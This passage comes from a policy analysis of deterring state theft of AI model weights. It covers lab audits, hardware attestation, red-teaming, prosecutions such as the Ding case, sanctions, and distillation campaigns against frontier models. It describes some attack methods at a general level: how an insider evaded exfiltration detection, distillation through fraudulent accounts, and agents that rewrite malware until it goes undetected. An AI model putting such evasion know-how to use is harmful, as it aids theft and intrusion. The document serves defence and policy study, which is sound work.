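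The differences between arms inspections and lab security audits matter more than the similarities. In arms control, the rival sends the inspectors or at least has a say in choosing them. A foreign intelligence service planning a theft has no agreement with the lab, so it must rely on an auditor picked by the lab or the lab's government, which makes it harder to convince. But because the auditor is on the lab's side, the attacker sees only what leaks. The auditor also has a broader task, since an arms inspector looks for a particular forbidden object while a security auditor has to judge whether any way in exists. That requires something closer to "anytime, anywhere" access.

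Coe and Vaynman consider a neutral monitor who sees everything and reports only whether a state is complying. In principle, the state could then show its compliance without revealing anything else to its rival. They warn that this works only if both sides trust the monitor, and that a rival might infiltrate the monitor, as the CIA reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

A security auditor would be an attractive target for the same reason, because its files describe the weaknesses of every lab it has visited. Suppose that reading the file on a strong lab would raise a thief's chance of success from 10% to 25%. If two passes deter the thief unless it gets that file, and it has a 20% chance of getting it, the lab's risk is 5%. Without an audit, the thief would attack and the risk would be 10%. The audit therefore lowers the lab's risk as long as the chance of a leak stays below 40%.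 If the attacker would go ahead regardless, the audit can only do harm, and the same 20% chance of a leak raises the lab's risk from 10% to 13%.

### Checking a machine instead of a company

The missile sensor worked because it gave the other side one narrow piece of information that they could trust. Computer hardware can do something similar through remote attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs it with the key. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters a single character of the code. Anyone can then check the signature against the manufacturer's records and compare the fingerprint with that of software whose code independent experts have read.

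Suppose a lab publishes the code that limits its outgoing data to one gigabyte a day, and lets outsiders check that the machines holding its weights run that code. A foreign intelligence service could then confirm that the limit was real without trusting the lab or any auditor. It would also learn exactly which software to search for mistakes, so the method suits only defences that still work when attackers can read their code.

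Attestation proves that a particular program is running on a particular machine. It doesn't show outsiders whether the program has a flaw, whether another copy of the weights sits on a research cluster with no limit, or whether an administrator with access to the building takes bribes. Outsiders also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which manages the keys by default, and a government that suspects American companies of working with American intelligence may not trust it. Routine updates are also a problem, because every change to the software changes its fingerprint.

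Gekker and colleagues write that the protected areas in today's processors also depend on dozens of components, and an attacker who compromises any one of them may be able to reach the weights. The paper proposes a secure weight module, a sealed device that would hold the weights, do all the computing on them and output almost nothing except answers, though it would not stop distillation. Outsiders could verify that the device was genuine and correctly set up before anyone loaded weights into it. Leading firms estimate that making such a device resist tampering by states would take between 18 months and four years, and the complete module is probably several years from production.

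### Who can imitate a state?

Somebody has to examine the lab to verify anything a chip can't prove. Companies already buy certificates such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, for which an accredited firm checks that a company has certain controls and follows them. These certificates help customers compare suppliers. But the company pays the firm and largely decides which systems to include, and the firm reviews evidence without trying to break in. A hacking team learns little from such a certificate that would deter it or help it attack.

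A red-team exercise tests the defences directly, like the hired attackers in the earlier example. The lab could publish the size of the team, how long it had, where it started from and whether it reached the weights, but keep the team's methods secret. But a team of ten working for six weeks puts in only 60 person-weeks. The operation that SL4 should withstand involves 100 specialists for a year, or 5,200 person-weeks, so the exercise is little more than 1% of its size.

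Gekker and colleagues say that labs can generally buy red-teaming that imitates criminal groups and some leading hacking organisations, but that no commercial service can fully simulate the most capable states. They add that organisations often underfund their testers, forbid the most realistic attacks and don't have to fix what the testers find. They propose giving the testers a head start, with an employee's login, physical access, full knowledge of the systems and the kind of access that an undiscovered software flaw would provide. They also suggest deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks for urgent ones, followed by a new test. A lab that published its result after the new test would reveal less to attackers.

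A test is harder to interpret when the testers get a head start. If they begin inside the network and take a month to reach the weights, a foreign service still has to guess how long it would need to get inside. But if testers who start inside never reach the weights, that would be more impressive than a dozen failures by outsiders with no help.

A government can do better, because its own hackers know what foreign services can do and may have the same kinds of tools. But its assessment deters no one while it stays classified. If the government announces that its national champion has passed, rivals will know it has a strong motive to exaggerate. A leak, such as the reported ratings near SL3, might persuade them more.

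The proposed SL5 standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in 2026, could give auditors a common list of requirements for defending against the most capable states. Attackers can read it too, but most measures that belong in a standard make theft harder even when the thief knows about them. The standard is still only a proposed first revision, so a lab can't yet hold a meaningful certificate for it.

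| Option | What an attacker learns | Use against a state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial certificate | That the lab follows ordinary good practice | Very little | The lab pays, and chooses much of the scope |
| Red-team exercise with a published result | How a team of known size fared | Some, if the team gets a head start | No commercial team matches the most capable states |
| Classified government assessment | Nothing, unless someone publishes or leaks it | The most realistic test | Rivals will doubt a favourable announcement |
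| SL5 standard | What a well-defended lab should have | A yardstick for other audits | Still at the proposal stage |
| Hardware attestation | Exactly which software guards the weights | Strong for one narrow claim | Covers neither people nor other copies |

Nobody yet knows how well any of these predicts theft. Gekker and colleagues call for research on whether different assessors reach the same conclusion about the same organisation, and whether organisations that score well suffer fewer incidents. The first study would be fairly easy to run, but the second would be very hard for weight theft because there are only a handful of labs and thefts may never be discovered.

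For a lab that wants to discourage a foreign service now, the most promising combination is probably a government-backed red team that announces its exercise in advance, plus attestation of the limit on outgoing data. The foreign service could check the attestation for itself, which might make it slightly more willing to believe the red team.

### Audits by law and by agreement

Lawmakers have begun to treat outside audits as the next step after disclosure. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of large AI developers. Such an audit helps against state attackers only if the standard it uses covers them. When auditors measure a company against its own framework, a company that promises only to stop criminals can pass without anyone checking whether it could stop an intelligence service. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which excludes states that specifically target the company, could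 produce that outcome.

What the auditor publishes matters as much. A short public summary that named the class of attacker the lab is secured against would give a foreign service something to react to, while a statement that the company complies with its framework would not. A long report sent only to regulators would reassure them but deter no one.

California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. This would address the weakness Edelman found in web seals, where outsiders could not easily see how the certifier treated complaints. The bill doesn't require auditors to examine weight security, and enrolment doesn't show that a firm can imitate a foreign hacking team. But if outsiders could see which auditors had faced complaints, an attacker would have less reason to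 distrust the others.

In September 2026, President Trump signed a White House accord with the leading AI companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. "Internal controls" could include protecting model weights from foreign intelligence services, but a company could read the phrase more narrowly.

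The accord could still help if the companies let their auditors speak publicly. Otherwise, a signatory that dislikes an auditor's findings can look for a more agreeable firm, and outsiders may never learn why it switched. Anthropic's rules let its own reviewers publish their criticism, which is one way to prevent this.

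## Do prosecutions and public accusations raise the price of theft?

An audit can deter thieves by showing that a theft would probably fail, and a government can try to deter them by convincing them that they will be punished afterwards. The United States has charged foreign hackers, publicly accused the services behind them and imposed sanctions on companies that profited. It first charged Chinese military hackers in 2014, and in 2024 it charged a Google engineer with stealing AI secrets. None of these cases involved model weights, but they are the best guide to what a government could expect if it stole some.

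### What the next thief learns from an indictment

A foreign service that reads an indictment, a formal criminal charge, can learn that the victim noticed the theft and that investigators traced it to particular people. If a conviction follows, the service also learns that somebody went to prison. Knowing that the victim noticed may lower the service's estimate of its chance of success, since a victim that notices early can stop a theft. The tracing and the prison sentence affect only the expected punishment, qL in the decision rule.

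That term is seldom large enough to deter a state by itself, so punishment works better as a supplement to good security. The table uses the same figures as before, with weights worth 100, an operation that costs 5 and a team that could earn 10 elsewhere.

| Chance of success the attacker expects | Expected punishment needed to deter it | Chance of punishment needed if L is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35 | Impossible |
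| 35% | 20 | 100% |
| 25% | 10 | 50% |
| 20% | 5 | 25% |
| 17% | 2 | 10% |

Prosecutions could therefore be enough to deter theft from a lab that attackers already think is fairly secure. A soft lab would need its government to threaten a much harsher punishment. If sanctions would cost the thief's government 200 instead of 20, a 17.5% chance of punishment would be enough to protect even the soft lab.

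A foreign intelligence service also knows how many operations it has run, which the public doesn't. If it has carried out 200 thefts and American prosecutors have charged its officers over six, it will put the chance of being named at about 3%. Indictments that alarm newspaper readers may therefore reassure the service, because it knows how many of its thefts led to no charges.

An indictment is more believable than a politician's accusation, because prosecutors commit themselves to proving it in court. But if the accused live in a country that won't hand them over, the prosecutors will probably never have to prove it. Outsiders can then judge the charge only by the details the prosecutors publish, and those details also show the accused intelligence service which of its habits gave it away.

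### Five officers

On 19 May 2014 the United States charged five members of a Chinese military unit with hacking American organisations. The US Department of Justice, in *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers* (2014), presented these as the first criminal charges against known state actors for hacking. The six victims worked in nuclear power, metals and solar energy, and one was a trade union. John Carlin, the official in charge of national security cases, said working for a government did not put a hacker beyond the reach of the law.

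Tandon (2014), in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China*, reported that China responded to the charges by summoning the American ambassador and suspending cooperation on cyber issues. The five officers stayed in China and never stood trial. The charges made it risky for them to visit any country that might arrest them, which is a small loss for officers who work at desks in China.

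In 2015, President Obama signed an order that let him put sanctions on people and organisations involved in hacking, and SecurityWeek mentions reports that his government was preparing sanctions against China. That September, he and President Xi Jinping promised that neither government would hack to steal intellectual property for an unfair economic advantage, or knowingly help others do so, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *FireEye research targets cyber espionage operating out of China* (2016).

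The promise covered theft that helps companies compete. It did not cover spying for government purposes, which both sides intended to continue. An intelligence service that stole model weights for its country's army or codebreakers could therefore argue that it had kept the promise.

### A 90 percent fall

*Red Line Drawn*, published by the American security company FireEye in June 2016, tracked network break-ins by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China. The number of break-ins began to fall in mid-2014 and dropped by 90% in two years. It fell fastest in the summer of 2015, before the two presidents made their agreement, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between late 2015 and mid-2016.

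FireEye offered several explanations. Xi was reforming the armed forces and bringing scattered hacking teams under central control, which might have reduced theft whatever Washington did. Private researchers had exposed Chinese operations, and the American government had brought charges and threatened sanctions. Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, thought that embarrassment had played a part. His earlier company, Mandiant, had exposed the five officers' unit in 2013, a year before the indictment.

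The decline began within weeks of the indictment, so the timing fits the indictment reasonably well as a cause. It fits the threat of sanctions better, because the decline was steepest when sanctions seemed likely. This would be consistent with the decision rule, since sanctions on a country's trade mean a far larger L than charges against five officers. But this is a single case in which all the possible causes overlapped, and there is no comparison country to show what would have happened without American pressure.

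FireEye could also count only the intrusions it noticed. Suppose Chinese groups carried out 100 intrusions a month in 2014 and FireEye saw 60 of them. If by 2016 the groups carried out 50 a month and hid them well enough that FireEye saw only 12%, it would have counted six. Its count would have fallen by 90% while the real number fell by half. FireEye found that the remaining activity had become more focused and calculated, which is what better-hidden operations might look like.

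### After the truce

The improvement, however large it was, did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement. A month later the Justice Department charged two men whom it linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, over intrusions at more than 45 technology companies. Prosecutors said the men's group had been breaking into firms that run other companies' computers since about 2014, and had continued while the agreement was in place. American pressure on the army's hackers may thus have moved some of the work to the ministry, a more skilful organisation.

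One Chinese intelligence officer did go to prison. Xu Yanjun, also of the Ministry of State Security, tried to obtain secrets about jet engine fan blades from an engineer at GE Aviation. The company worked with the FBI, and police in Belgium arrested Xu in April 2018 when he travelled there to meet the engineer. A jury in Ohio convicted him in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years. The United States sent him home in November 2024 in exchange for Americans held in China.

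Xu's case is a warning to officers who go abroad to recruit employees, a kind of theft that labs have good reason to fear. It doesn't threaten hackers who never leave their home country. The prisoner exchange also weakens the warning, because a government that can trade prisoners can promise its officers that they probably won't serve all of a long sentence.

### Failure, or one tool among several?

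At the end of 2018, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, and Robert Williams, a China specialist at Yale, judged that the American strategy of charging Chinese hackers had failed. Officials had said the charges would deter the hackers, but they were still describing large-scale theft. Goldsmith and Williams worried that many charges without a defendant in court might be worse than doing nothing, since they could show that the United States knew who was stealing from it and had no stronger response.

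Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defended the charges in a 2020 article. They thought critics had expected charges alone to deter attackers. Charges can also inform companies and allies about an attacker, help a government prepare sanctions, restrict the travel of the accused and show which kinds of spying the government refuses to accept. In their view, a government should judge charges by what they add to its other measures.

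The two sides partly disagree about what counts as success. The charges did not stop theft, but they may have made it less common than it would otherwise have been. FireEye's count is the closest thing to evidence on that question, and it is ambiguous. Hinck and Maurer's defence of the charges is hard to refute, because almost any charge informs somebody of something. Whether theft stopped is the more important test for a lab with one irreplaceable file, since fewer thefts overall would not help it if its own weights were stolen.

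Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, give the Stimson Center's case for holding attackers to account. They point out that governments first used deterrence in law enforcement, where nobody expects a final victory and the authorities keep applying the rules. This is a fair answer to people who call deterrence useless whenever an attack occurs. The comparison's weak point is that courts do imprison burglars but rarely imprison state hackers.

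They want governments to announce which actions will bring a response, agree on common standards of evidence for naming attackers, and combine charges with sanctions and diplomatic measures. (Microsoft, a frequent target of state hackers, helped fund the project.) The two researchers also explain that penalties for spying have stayed low because most governments spy and avoid imposing punishments they wouldn't want to suffer themselves. To threaten heavy sanctions over stolen model weights, the United States would have to persuade others that this differs from ordinary espionage, as it tried to do for commercial theft in 2014.

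### The engineer who advertised

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that lets AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. From May 2022 he copied confidential documents into the notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) counts more than 500 files uploaded by May 2023. Prosecutors later raised the count to 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

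The documents described Google's own AI chips, the systems it builds from other companies' chips, and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer. A limit on outgoing data can't prevent this kind of theft. At 100 kilobytes a page, the whole collection would come to 1.4 gigabytes, which could be sent out in two days under the one-gigabyte daily limit used earlier.

Google logged file transfers, but Ding's method helped him avoid immediate detection. Google did not notice anything until 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January.

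On 29 December Google learned that Ding had pitched to investors at a conference in Beijing, presenting himself as the head of a start-up, Zhisuan. This led its staff to lock his laptop and go back through its logs, where they found the earlier uploads, 19 months after the first one. Camera footage from the office entrance showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge while he was in China. The FBI searched for evidence on 6 January, the day before his flight.

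A former defence official, Nicholas Eftimiades, told The Wire China that he had seen such behaviour in other cases, "but not quite as blatantly". A recruit working for an intelligence service wouldn't look for investors. Google kept good enough records to reconstruct the theft once it had a reason to look, which may worry a careful insider. But the case doesn't show that Google would have had a reason to look if Ding hadn't given it one.

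### A theft without a state

Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious offence that requires the defendant to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or something it controls. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

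The evidence for a state link concerned his plans. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he would help China to have computing power "on par with the international level". The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that he meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government by building an AI supercomputer and designing chips.

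Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the law doesn't require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft. He nevertheless threw out the espionage convictions in August 2026, because the theft charges covered uploads between May 2022 and April 2023 and the evidence about the Chinese government dated from the following autumn. He found no sign that Ding's Chinese colleagues belonged to the government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his finding that by the end of 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

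Chhabria upheld the theft convictions. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution. Each theft count carried up to ten years, but the standard range for the sentence was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, and Chhabria thought that too lenient. Ding is appealing against his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing against the dismissal of the espionage charges.

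The ruling makes it harder to use such cases against a government. Intelligence services that want a lab's secrets can work through private companies, investors and talent programmes, and can wait until after the theft to offer official support. That would leave prosecutors with much the same evidence as they had in Ding's case. Adams and Brown (2026), two lawyers writing for other lawyers, note in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that even a defendant's ineptitude can undermine the proof that he meant to help a foreign state.

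On 19 October 2026 the State Department went further, without needing a court. It put sanctions on Zhisuan; on MiraclePlus, the start-up programme that had bought a stake in Zhisuan; and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It used a 2022 law that covers anyone who knowingly engages in or benefits from significant theft of American trade secrets. The listing for one MiraclePlus fund, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), freezes the fund's property and bans almost all transactions with it.

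Zhisuan has little left to lose, since Ding's lawyers had already described it as defunct. MiraclePlus invests in many start-ups, and the sanctions on it may lead other Chinese investors to ask founders where their technology came from. Beijing expressed "firm opposition" and promised unspecified measures in return, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). It also denied that China's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets. The five companies' losses would be a small consideration for a government deciding whether to order the theft of a leading model.

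The Justice Department has continued to bring cases over AI hardware. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, but these concern exports to China, not the theft of secrets.

### The employee and the paymaster

Prison threatens an employee far more than it threatens the government that pays him. Ding's lawyers told the court that he would never again hold a position of trust at a technology company and might have to leave the United States. They argued that the publicity was enough to deter others, but the judge disagreed and mentioned deterrence when he explained the sentence. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence does. If so, Google's logs may have discouraged its other engineers more than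 the difference between three months at home and a year in prison did.

Fear of prosecution mostly raises the bribe that a foreign government has to offer an employee. Suppose an engineer values the harm of getting caught, including prison and his lost career, at $10 million. If he sees a 10% chance of getting caught, a bribe of more than $1 million leaves him better off on average. If a few well-publicised convictions raise his estimate to 40%, the government has to offer more than $4 million. The extra $3 million is 30% of the budget that RAND assumes for a standard operation by a leading state, but only 0.3% of the budget for a top-priority one.

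Some employees will refuse any bribe, and more of them may report the offer if they expect the intelligence service to be caught. Convictions could then do the service much more than financial harm, because a rejected approach exposes the recruiter. Xu's arrest followed that pattern.

But heavy sentences can also make blackmail easier. A recruiter can ask an employee for a minor file, then threaten to expose him unless he hands over more. The threat is stronger if the employee would face a longer sentence for the first file. A lab can weaken it by promising leniency to anyone who comes forward early, though prosecutors would have to agree.

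Weak prosecutions can do harm. Under the China Initiative, which began in Donald Trump's first term, the Justice Department brought a series of mostly failed cases against American academics of Chinese origin. Rights groups criticised it, and the Biden administration ended it in 2022. Labs employ many researchers born in China, who are among the people a Chinese intelligence service is most likely to approach. If these researchers expect to become suspects, they have less reason to report an approach.

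### Security on trial

A company that wants a thief convicted of stealing a trade secret has to let prosecutors discuss how it protects the secret. American law treats information as a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret. The Ding indictment therefore lists Google's measures, including guards, cameras, identity checks on devices, two-step logins and restricted network access for staff travelling to countries such as China. It describes an alert that compares where an employee's badge was scanned with where he logged in, and explains how Ding moved documents out without setting off an immediate alarm.

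His lawyers then attacked Google's security measures. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reported their claims that more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents at issue, that some of the documents bore no confidentiality notice, and that nobody seemed to understand the labelling system. Prosecutors had written in the first indictment that Google restricted the trade secrets to staff who needed them for their work. The two claims may concern different documents, because prosecutors later widened the case from four categories of trade secrets to seven. The jury decided that Google had done enough to protect its secrets.

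A foreign service could learn from this that Google had a very large number of potential recruits. It could learn less about how to steal weights, because companies usually guard weights more closely than design documents, and because Google has had years to fix any weaknesses the trial exposed.

The law limits how much a trade-secret prosecution reveals. Judges must issue whatever orders are necessary to keep the secrets confidential, as far as a fair trial allows. Protective orders usually let the defence study sensitive documents but not pass them on, and the judge can seal court filings. If a judge orders the disclosure of a trade secret, prosecutors can appeal before the verdict. The owner can also explain to the judge, under seal, why the information should stay hidden.

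A separate 1980 law, the Classified Information Procedures Act, covers government secrets. A defendant who wants to use classified information has to give notice before the trial, and the judge decides in a closed hearing whether the information is relevant. The government can ask to replace it with an unclassified summary, or to admit the facts it would prove. If the judge finds the substitute unfair to the defendant and the attorney general still refuses to release the original, the judge can dismiss the charges.

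These rules matter most if American spies discovered the theft. Suppose an agent inside a foreign service reports that the service has a lab's weights. A trial might reveal the agent, so the government may keep quiet and not charge the thieves, even though investigators know who they are. The thieves' estimate of q will then be lower than the true chance of being traced.

A lab can limit what a prosecution reveals about its security by choosing which measures to offer as proof. It only has to show that its measures were reasonable, so it can cite physical keys, two-person approval and staff contracts, which still work when attackers know about them, and leave out its decoys and alarm thresholds. But defence lawyers will look for the gaps. If the accused hacker never comes to court, no defence lawyer will ask questions, and the lab reveals only what prosecutors put in the indictment.

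A trial can help a lab's reputation for security, because witnesses testify under oath and the other side has a strong incentive to prove them wrong. Most audits don't offer both. But a jury can find a company's measures reasonable without deciding that they would stop a state attacker.

### Accusing the distillers

On 9 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cyber security agency, warned that Chinese AI companies were using distillation against leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The warning concerned large campaigns by six China-based companies against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The White House has also promised to share intelligence on the subject with OpenAI, Anthropic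 and Google.

Prosecutors would have trouble turning these accusations into charges. A lab sells its model's answers to the public, so it would be hard for the lab to claim each one as a secret. Customers who train a rival model on those answers, a practice called distillation, may break the terms they agreed to, but Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026), a Polish report on the Ding sanctions, notes that the legal status of distillation is less clear than that of ordinary trade-secret theft.

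Accusations may still hurt companies more than they would an intelligence service, because companies want foreign customers, investors and American chips, and an official warning can put all of these at risk. In October, nearly six weeks later, Washington sanctioned Ding's backers, showing that it was willing to punish firms as well as individuals, although it used a law on trade-secret theft that may not fit distillation.

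Publicly accusing companies of distillation has not ended it so far. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September it listed distillation among seven kinds of misuse it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one illicit distillation case involving the company's most capable class of models. Anthropic introduced that class only in the spring, so this campaign must have come after the February accusation, though not necessarily from the same companies.

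The labs are better placed to measure whether the accusations reduced distillation attempts than anyone is to measure the effect on weight theft, because distillation requires the copier to keep sending requests to the lab's own servers. They could start by counting suspicious requests each month before and after each accusation. This count would have the same flaw as FireEye's, because it would miss companies that had learned to disguise their accounts.

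Reducing what attackers gain from distillation would also make theft more attractive. In the earlier example, if public accusations and blocked accounts cut that gain from 60 to 20, stealing the weights would add 80 instead of 40.

Anthropic's September report gives another reason to doubt that exposure will stay expensive for state hackers. It describes a Russian-speaking group, with methods matching those of a known state espionage team, that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware. If they did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. In the earlier example, hidden alarms that exposed a tool worth 50 raised the chance of success a service needed from 20 to 45 percent. If AI lets the service replace the tool for 10, the same alarms raise it only from 16 to 21 percent. This reasoning applies to malware that an agent can rewrite,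 but much less to a rare software flaw, which the service loses for good once the software's maker fixes it.
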